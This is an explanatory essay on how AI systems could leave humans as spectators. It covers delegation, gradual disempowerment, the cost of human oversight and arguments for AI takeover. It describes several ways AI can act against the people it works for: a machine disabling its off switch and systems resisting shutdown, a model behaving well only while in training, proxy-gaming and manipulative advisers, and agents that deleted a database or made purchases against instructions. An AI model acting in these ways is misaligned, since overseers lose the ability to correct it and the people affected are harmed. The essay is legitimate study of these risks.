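# How Gains in AI Capability Could Leave Humans as Spectators

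## What human control is and how it can be lost

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that would otherwise require human thought. AI systems outperform people in a growing number of fields, and they now drive cars, trade shares and help decide who gets a loan. Loss of control is the usual name for the worry that people might become unable to direct, correct or stop these systems. The mathematician I. J. Good raised this worry in 1965, before such systems existed. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design still better machines, and he doubted that people could count on keeping it docile. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) begins its history of the subject with Good.

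Legislators have since begun to address loss of control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a California law that counts loss of control among the incidents AI developers should report. It also cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which obliges developers to assess the risk.

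Much of the debate concerns takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes. But people can also lose control without a takeover, if they hand over one decision after another because machines decide better or more cheaply. Writers call this slower process gradual disempowerment. It ends with people as spectators, who see the outcomes of decisions and may well benefit from them, but whose choices no longer affect those outcomes.

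### Models, weights and agents

An AI model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and the program that applies them. An automated process adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples until the model's outputs are right often enough; developers do not choose them one by one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach, known as machine learning, with an older kind of AI that runs on rules people wrote and can therefore read. The paper notes that machine learning typically produces systems that are more opaque and harder to predict.

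Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models.

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a browser, a code editor or an account. Many models write text called a chain of thought while they work on a problem, before they give the answer. People who supervise agents read the chain of thought as well as the result, looking for signs of trouble.

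### Control as setting and reaching goals

Official definitions of loss of control differ. Under the EU code, as Stix and colleagues point out, people have lost control once they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 used a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists loss of control under malfunctions and covers human autonomy in a separate chapter under systemic risks. The case where humans become spectators arguably fits both categories.

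Chin and colleagues define human control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that physics forbids, such as traveling faster than light, and goals that depend on luck, such as winning the lottery. It also excludes outcomes that occur whatever people do, such as the sunrise. By this definition, people could have what they want and still be spectators. Suppose machines ran an economy so well that everybody had food and a home. People would not be in control of their prosperity, because it would come to them much like the sunrise, regardless of what they did.

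Chin and colleagues draw on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves, to name four things that control requires. One is the ability to set goals and to reset them when circumstances change. For example, a tourist who meets a traffic jam on the way to the airport can take another road or book a later flight, but would miss the plane and lose the holiday by insisting on the original route.

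Human control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing is poor, for example, when a bus company measures demand only through its timetable app. Elderly passengers hardly appear in the data, so the company may cut the routes they depend on.

A controller must also be able to counter whatever disturbances its environment produces, a condition the cyberneticist Ashby called requisite variety. A heating system that copes with a mild winter may not meet this condition in a blizzard. An office that can answer any single complaint doesn't meet it when a thousand arrive on the same day.

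When the parts of a system have their own goals, those goals must be compatible with the goals of the whole system. A delivery driver who earns a bonus for scanning parcels at the customer's address can scan a parcel and keep it. If he steals the entire truckload, the company has lost control of its deliveries, even though the driver is in control as far as his own goals are concerned. Whether "people" are in control therefore depends on which people and which level of goals we mean.

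These requirements conflict. Strict rules keep a company's drivers in line with its goals but make them less able to cope with a closed road. Organisations therefore often give up control of the details to keep control of the result, so handing over a decision does not by itself mean losing control.

Some theorists deny that anyone controls an economy or a state. Watson and Brezovec, for example, argue that outsiders can perturb a social system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions and watching the response is already an imperfect kind of control, and that without the concept of control nobody could distinguish systems that people can steer from those they can't. This reply seems right, but their definition leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to context, so a great deal counts as lost control, even a cold room in a blizzard. A definition this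 wide helps explain how control fails but does little to show how much a given failure matters.

### From better performance to lost decisions

Gains in AI capability can turn people into spectators in four steps. A system becomes better than people at a task, people let it make the decisions, they become unable to check those decisions, and finally they become unable to take back the power to make them. A hypothetical bank can illustrate how each step leads to the next.

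Loan officers at a bank read applications and decide which to approve. The bank then trains a model on its old loans and tests it. In the trial, 3% of the borrowers the model picks fail to repay, compared with 5% of those the officers pick. Nobody has lost any control yet. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes illegitimate power over other people, which always comes at their expense, from the power to do things, which need not. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become wealthy while making everyone else healthier.

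At first the model only advises, and a loan officer makes the final decision. Officers overrule it less and less, because doing so takes time and usually turns out to be a mistake, and because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. After two years the bank lets the model decide alone. Letting an AI system make a decision that a person used to make is called delegation. The bank may still be in control without making each decision, because it sets the lending policy, watches the losses and can switch the model off.

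Next, the bank loses the ability to check the model's decisions. The model now decides 20,000 applications a day, and six people review them. Chin and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a task exceeds the overseer's abilities, the overseer freezes and does nothing, and the loop fails predictably. The bank's default figures still look good, but they don't show the applicants the model wrongly refused, because a person who never got a loan can never repay it. Nobody at the bank can see that the model learned to keep defaults low rather than to lend to everyone who would repay, as the bank wanted.

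By the time anyone suspects a problem, the bank has dismissed its loan officers and trained no new ones, and its customers expect an answer in seconds. Chin and colleagues write that an organisation may be unable to change its AI system's goals because replacing the system would cost too much or be practically impossible, as with software that runs on a blockchain and that nobody can halt. The bank's managers have become spectators who still see the results of its lending and profit from them.

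None of these links is inevitable. The bank could have kept a few officers in practice, or lent to a small random share of the refused applicants to see who repaid. The order can also vary, since a machine-learning model is usually opaque from the day its training ends. Opacity becomes more dangerous once the model also makes the decisions. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) says that while people still operate an opaque system themselves, they can usually constrain it or turn it off when it surprises them. An opaque system that acts on its own may make a mistake before anyone can intervene.

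### Untraceable use and opacity

People can lose the ability to check AI in two ways. The first is untraceable use, which no developer, regulator or affected person can count, locate or attribute. The second is opacity, where people cannot follow how a system reaches its output, even when the output is right. Lending has examples of each problem alone, both together, and neither.

| | People can follow how the system reaches its output | People cannot follow how the system reaches its output |
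|---|---|---|
| People can trace its use | A bank scores applicants with a published table of points and logs each decision | A bank logs every decision of its large model, but nobody can explain a refusal |
| People cannot trace its use | A broker quietly sorts clients with a short automated list of rules and tells no one | A broker alters an open-weight model on a private computer and lets it choose which clients to put forward |

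Tracking AI systems and explaining their decisions require different tools. A regulator could use logs, registers and identity tags for agents to find out which system refused an applicant and when, but not why. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, might be able to find the reasons. But they can do this only for a model they have access to, and their methods cannot show how many copies are running elsewhere.

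A similar distinction appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev. Its companion report on agents lists traceable identity, auditability and legibility as separate principles. The main report explains why both problems are pressing. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, and nobody can recall weights once they are released. The leading developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to understand the oversight.

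The two losses also leave people with different options. A regulator who can trace a model to a bank but can't understand how it works can still order the bank to switch it off, without knowing what is wrong with it. If she can understand the model but can't trace who is using it, she may know exactly what is wrong and have nobody to send the order to.

### Degrees and forms of loss

Stix and colleagues sort losses of control by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but could roughly estimate the economic cost of only 12. They call an event a deviation if its cost falls below $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted US government threshold for a national-level event. For instance, one AI coding system wiped a company's database against instructions, and a shopping agent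 bought goods when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control, which includes 8 of the 12 scenarios, does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great expense. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, and includes the other 4 scenarios, which all end in human extinction.

This scale measures disasters better than it measures people becoming spectators. Stix and colleagues use economic cost to measure both severity and persistence, with the same estimate for each, so in practice the two axes measure the same thing. A society whose machines made every decision would score very low if those decisions were profitable. Stix and colleagues also leave human disempowerment out of their scope because it is so uncertain. They do concede that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can name the moment it happened.

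Bales fills part of the gap, although he had takeover in mind. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who drills a willing team for its own good has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, company and meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The spectator's condition is closest to disenfranchisement. Bales's categories help explain why it is easy to miss, since people could lose all influence over events while they ate well and took orders from no one. Bales leaves open whether every such loss would be bad.

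### What each kind of evidence can establish

An argument can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, and so which premises need testing, but not that those premises are true. Bales acknowledges this limit in his own subject, where the likelihood of takeover depends on empirical questions that philosophers are often poorly placed to answer. The same limit applies to mathematical models, which are arguments with quantities in them.

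Experiments on loss of control always take place under artificial conditions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that the event is fully visible only afterwards, when it may be too late to reverse, so researchers have to use contained simulations. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives (the pursuit of goals that people did not intend), dangerous capabilities and evasion of monitoring. The scores correlated strongly (0.84) with how often the models failed across 400 cases, though all of these cases were simulated.

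In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 other studies, partly on whether such results carry over to real use. None scored high on that question. They judge loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. The studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them. Uuk and colleagues also exclude the passive route, in which people delegate decisions until oversight becomes impractical, which is how the bank's managers became spectators.

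Observing real use and real incidents avoids the artificial setting. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish indicators, the behaviours that would in theory signal loss of control, from indications, the documented cases of those behaviours. A reliable record shows that something happened, and at least how often, but it cannot rule out further cases. Untraceable use is by definition left out of the count, and Uuk and colleagues warn that the most serious incidents may go undetected.

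Case histories follow a single field over years, so they can show the links in sequence and whether people ever took back a decision they had delegated. There are few of them, though, and writers tend to pick them because they already know the outcome. Surveys and forecasts show what people believe and expect. They give direct evidence of how much people trust machines, which helps to explain why people delegate, but a survey's evidence on whether the machines deserve that trust is only as good as its respondents' knowledge.

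## Arguments that competition moves decisions from people to machines

People could become spectators even if no AI system ever sought power. Fast, cheap machines and competition among their owners would be enough. The oldest part of this argument, about speed, comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics.

### Machines too fast to correct

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people cannot always step in and change what a machine they built does, though many at the time assumed they could. He granted that people may come to understand any machine they build, given enough time. But they may understand it only long after it has finished its task, when criticism no longer helps, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop.

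One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory did what he asked, and he could have stopped it on any day, but he lacked the information to know that he should. Wiener compares this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls over because they can't sense where their limbs are.

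This did not require very intelligent machines. Wiener reported that draughts programs of the time could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt "had better be quite sure" of the purpose put into it.

Wiener doesn't explain why the owner never ran the factory more slowly or counted his stock each week. A machine can work too fast for people to correct it, but people would accept that speed only if they had a reason to.

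### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), added an argument about purposes. The first half of his *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow catastrophe that does not require any machine to seek power.

Trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It cannot use the same method to help Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure whether it has succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to make measurable goals much easier to reach while progress on other goals lags behind.

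Institutions would then base decisions on stand-ins for their goals, such as reported crime for actual crime, or profit for value to customers. For a while the stand-in and the real goal would improve together. Eventually the easiest way to lower reported crime would be to suppress complaints, and the easiest way to raise profit would be to manipulate customers or capture regulators. Investors would still own shares and would be richer than ever on paper. They would try to use their profits to affect the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded, leaving them as spectators.

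Christiano expects people to notice these failures at first and repair the measures. Later the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand them to machines, which also work towards measurable goals. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

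Organisations pursued bad measures long before AI, and people often caught and corrected them. Christiano concedes that in the short term the process would look much like corporate lobbying. His conclusion depends on whether machines would find ways to satisfy a measure without serving its purpose faster than people could fix the measure. He gives reasons to think they would, but doesn't estimate either rate.

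### Companies run by machines for one another

Competition could create the incentive missing from Wiener's factory. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, tells a story about this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021).

In his story, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every company adopts the software. The most automated companies close deals fastest and increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing. In time they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The workers leave with generous retirement packages, and consumers get very cheap goods.

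Because human-run banks are too slow for them, these companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail as a result. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts find no harm to act on, because the test in competition law is whether consumers are worse off. Much later, the web starts to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but by then people depend on it too heavily to stop it.

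Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, correcting or shutting down one company's AI would not remove the competition that produced it.

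But a company whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders could automate just as fully, trade in the same network about as efficiently, and spend the profits as the shareholders wished. Critch reaches a different ending because he assumes that each company's true objective is an opaque product of training for productive business, which means the machines are misaligned from the start. If they were aligned with shareholders, he would need a further premise, perhaps that serving shareholders makes a company less competitive, or that such companies can together ruin something none of them owns, as polluters do with the air.

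### The six claims of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed the argument most fully. They call an economy, state or culture "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want. They make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments shape our future, and at present they broadly produce what people want. Nothing in their nature guarantees this.
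2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they also supply the labour and thought without which the systems could not run.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people have.
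5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If misalignment grows in several systems together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The second claim is the least familiar and supports most of what follows. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the influence they get from being needed, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without them.

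### How being needed gives people influence

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned a wage too. If machines did the work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Strikes would also lose their force, because employers could replace strikers with software.

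Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may compete for the complex work too. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that machines seem likely to acquire, which would speed up the replacement of people even before the machines have those skills.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs educated workers and motivated troops has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and automated its police and army would be in a similar position, and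 could also predict and prevent protests.

The comparison with oil states supports a tendency that has exceptions. Norway found its oil after it had become a democracy, and it has remained one. Established institutions may outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, although Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run the country.

Culture has relied on people because ideas could spread only through them. An idea that badly harmed the communities that held it tended to disappear when those communities failed. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas themselves, which weakens this check on harmful ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found that models from other companies would adopt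 the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The personality did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

### How a loss in one domain spreads

These systems can keep each other in check, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the same connections. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes.

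Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. Suppose AI takes over most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government's payments, which gives it leverage over them. They also lose the leverage they had over the government, because it no longer needs their taxes. Giving citizens more direct power over the government would help only if their opinions were still their own, and by then AI might be shaping the culture that forms those opinions.

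Tobacco also shows the limits of this reasoning. Governments eventually restricted smoking despite opposition from a rich industry, so one system can correct another. Kulveit and colleagues establish that losses can spread and that many people would have an incentive to let them spread, but not how often such corrections would fail.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms of disempowerment for each domain. In relative disempowerment, people may stay wealthy or even grow wealthier while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

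| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on investments or state payments, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions | AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain them | Citizens live under rules they cannot understand, in a state that treats them as a risk to manage |
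| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a culture that AI mostly produces | People cannot follow the culture around them, and it manipulates them |

Humans who become spectators are in a state of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

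Relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment only under additional premises. If people's share of world income fell to a tenth while the world became a hundred times richer, they would have ten times as much as before. They would be safe as long as their property rights held and machines did not drive up the price of land and energy faster than their incomes rose. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why these protections might fail but do not estimate the probability that they will.

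### The cost of checking every decision

Competition can push people out of decisions. Suppose two firms process insurance claims for other companies, and each uses an AI system that decides 600 claims an hour. A reviewer needs ten minutes to check a claim properly, so one person can check 6 an hour. One firm reviews every claim and needs 100 reviewers at a time, while the other reviews a random 5%, or 30 claims an hour, and needs 5.

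If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, full review adds $6.67 to the cost of each claim, and the sample adds $0.33. Suppose both firms charge $10 a claim and spend $2 on everything else. The careful firm makes $1.33 on each claim and the rival makes $7.67. If the rival cuts its price to $8, it still makes $5.67 a claim. The careful firm then loses $0.67 on every claim if it matches the price, and loses its customers if it doesn't.

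The careful firm could cut its reviewers to 5 and still require a person to approve every claim. Each reviewer would then have to approve 120 claims an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for a review that takes ten minutes. The firm would still be following its rule, but the reviewers would be approving claims without properly checking them.

Errors also cost money. If 1% of decisions are wrong, each system makes 6 errors an hour. If reviewers catch every error they look at, which experiments with real reviewers give reason to doubt, full review catches all 6 and the sample catches 0.3 on average. The careful firm spends an extra $3,800 an hour to catch the other 5.7, or about $667 each. Full review therefore pays only if an uncaught error costs the firm more than that. More generally, it pays when the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error exceeds the cost of checking one decision.

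So the case for checking weakens as the system improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, an uncaught error would have to cost the firm more than $6,667 before full review saved money. The calculation also counts only the firm's own losses. A person whose claim the system wrongly refuses may lose $5,000 and never learn why, while the firm loses nothing.

The rival can still get a fair estimate of its system's overall error rate within a few weeks, because it checks 240 claims in an eight-hour day. Rare faults are harder to detect. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 would occur about every 17 hours of operation but would turn up in the sample only about once in 333 hours.

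### The case that firms will keep control

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that reviewing every AI decision is impractical. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that requiring human approval for each decision usually leads to people approving decisions without real review or to losing out to a less safe competitor. But they regard such approval as an extreme form of oversight, and they expect people to stay in control by other means.

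Firms can audit a system before deploying it and regularly afterwards. They can monitor it and call in a person when it behaves unexpectedly, install circuit breakers that stop it at a set threshold, restrict its access to what it needs, and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will increasingly work on specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to tending machines. On this view, the firm that samples 5% of its claims may have good control, provided it acts on what it finds.

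They also think people will have time to develop these methods. Electric power took nearly 40 years to clearly raise productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In high-stakes uses such as predicting crime or insurance risk, most organisations still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They had reason to be cautious about more complex tools. A system from the health software company Epic appeared accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it had partly relied on doctors' diagnoses.

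The adoption figures in the essay are from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI has become far more capable since then, so we can infer little about current use from these figures. The distinction between having access to AI and relying on it at work still matters. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of users overnight, while people and organisations take much longer to change how they work. They add that malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation all discourage doctors from handing over a diagnosis to AI.

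Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that carelessness is bad for business comes mainly from self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe that safety partly determined which companies succeeded.

This evidence is good, but it covers a favourable case. When a car crashes, people can see it and know who made the car. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media, where harms are hard to attribute, companies pushed each other towards more aggressive recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. A wrongly refused insurance claim is closer to the social media case. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although the pressure to delegate may be greatest in competition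 between armies.

More fundamentally, their argument concerns systems that make mistakes, but gradual disempowerment could happen through systems that work well. If a firm's AI makes good decisions for years while its staff forget how to make them, the firm has no accident to learn from, and it would profit each time it handed the AI more decisions.

Slow adoption doesn't settle the question either. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a change can arrive gradually and still differ in kind from every earlier one. Electricity transformed factories even though the process took decades. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but they may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but they argue that even then the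 main limits would lie outside the technology, in laws, organisations and habits.

### Whether obedient AI would keep people in charge

If developers solved the technical problem of controlling AI, every system would do what its owner asked and shut down on command. Owners could tell their systems to look after human interests, and voters could elect governments that tax or restrict automated companies. Obedient AI advisers could warn people that they were losing influence and help them negotiate a remedy. People would have delegated almost everything but would still choose the goals.

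Wiener wrote that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master. The analogy is imperfect because the slave had interests of his own, while an obedient AI is assumed to have none. Still, people who cannot judge an obedient AI's advice have little choice but to follow it.

Ownership may be a weak basis for power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were people, though, so the example doesn't show that power would pass to machines.

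A stronger counter-argument is that disempowerment could become permanent even while every off switch worked, because owners might be unable to afford to use theirs. For example, AI might run two rival companies from top to bottom. If both pause their systems to correct them, each earns $8 million that year. If neither pauses, the uncorrected faults hurt both and each earns $6 million. If only one pauses, it loses its customers and earns $2 million, while the other earns $12 million. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company earns more by carrying on, whatever the other does, so neither pauses, even though both would earn more if both did.

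A law that made both companies pause would solve their problem. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, in which firms competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. But there is no world government to impose such a law on countries. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

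Shutting down the machines would also do more harm over time. As people lost their skills and organisations dropped their manual backups, food supplies and hospitals would stop working without the machines. Those who profited from the machines would lobby to keep them running. Christiano said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that once a collective AI system is much more powerful than humans, people have no alternative to it and eventually cannot reverse the change. He added that such a system could clearly stop them from reversing it. Obedient AI would not stop them, but they would still lack an alternative.

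Owners might willingly give up the off switch because they come to believe that AI systems have moral standing, or because they fear that a hacker or a hostile board member would use it against them. Legislators might also grant AI systems a right not to be shut down. Selection could also make shutdown harder. Among systems that are indifferent to shutdown, some will interfere with it as a side effect of pursuing other goals. Those systems would run longer, and people might copy them more often.

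These routes are possible, but nobody has shown that any of them is likely. As long as the switches work, people could still reverse the handover if they agreed to. So if AI is obedient, whether the loss is permanent depends largely on whether people can coordinate before they become too dependent on AI to try.

A sceptic might also doubt that people have much control to lose. Even now, a majority of citizens can't reliably make a company turn off a particular data centre, because laws and procedures protect the company. Wealth and power were concentrated in few hands long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that every earlier system, however unjust, still relied on people and would eventually collapse if it failed to meet their basic needs. That answer seems right, but it applies only once machines can replace nearly everyone, and until then AI may simply be adding to an old problem.

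### What would refute the argument

Several premises of the argument are empirical, and each could turn out to be false.

| Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI replaces human work in general, instead of moving people into new work | Labour keeps its share of GDP for years after AI can do most existing jobs |
| Firms that check their AI strictly lose to firms that don't | Careful firms keep or gain customers, even where errors are hard to see or attribute |
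| Institutions serve people largely because they need them | Governments that no longer rely on their citizens' work or taxes stay as responsive as before |
| Losses in one domain spread to others | Governments or public pressure repeatedly restore human decisions in industries that had automated them |
| People cannot take delegated decisions back | Organisations regularly take them back at a cost they can bear |

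Some of the necessary measurements don't exist yet. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear and lasting AI lead in either field would undermine their view that people can keep up with AI in most work that matters. A lead in forecasting would also give governments a good reason to defer to machines.

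Evidence alone cannot settle whether relative disempowerment would be bad for people who were rich, safe and free to live as they liked. But any organisation can test whether it could still take decisions back from its machines. For example, the insurance firm could switch its system off for a day and see whether its staff can process the claims.

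## Arguments that an AI system, or a few people using one, could seize control

Competition could turn people into spectators even if every AI system stayed obedient. An older worry is that some systems would disobey and take control. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, raised it in his 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected thinking machines to overtake human abilities before long, and said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not explain why they would do so, but later writers have tried to. Others have pointed out that a few people could use perfectly obedient machines to seize control.

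### The premises of the takeover argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises. He estimated how likely each was to hold by 2070, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion | 65% |
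| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

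These figures multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The figures are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to each of them. For example, raising only the third premise to 80% gives a result of about 10%.

The reasoning behind the middle premises starts with developers, who have good reason to build systems that pursue goals because a user can give such a system a task without explaining how to do it. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers or access, and harder to reach if someone switches the system off. Systems with very different final goals would therefore have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown, even without a survival instinct. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

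A calculation based on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows when a machine would do better by disabling its off switch. Suppose a machine is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner. Going ahead is worth 0 on average. If the machine lets the owner decide, and the owner blocks the action when it is bad, the average rises to 5, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. Now suppose the machine is certain that the action is worth +10, and the owner wrongly blocks one good action in five. Going ahead is worth 10 and asking is worth 8, so by its own calculation the machine does better with the switch disabled. If it is wrong about the action, the owner can no longer correct it.

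Training may not produce the goals that developers intend. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its behaviour during training had been equally consistent with the goal of collecting the coin and the goal of reaching that spot. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the premise that some systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well until developers were no longer able to retrain it, and then stop.

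The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares people in this position to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, she says that interviews and references may not show him which candidates care about his interests and which just interview well.

Wide deployment would then give AI systems the means to seize control, because people would already have given them a great deal of power before any system sought more. AI Impacts also raises the objection that people already own software that is far better than they are at what it does, and it hasn't disempowered them. That record is less reassuring about systems that can plan across many fields and act on their own than about narrow tools such as chess programs.

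In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, starts from similar premises but expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. Such AI would substantially surpass people in every capacity. MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent extinction.

MIRI and Carlsmith differ partly over how fast AI will improve. MIRI argues that AI is unlikely to stay near the human level for long. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Carlsmith puts less weight on a sudden jump. AlphaGo Zero could practise against itself millions of times because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but no system can rehearse overthrowing a government in that way. A slower rise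 would give people time to notice failed attempts and respond.

### Whether AI power would come at people's expense

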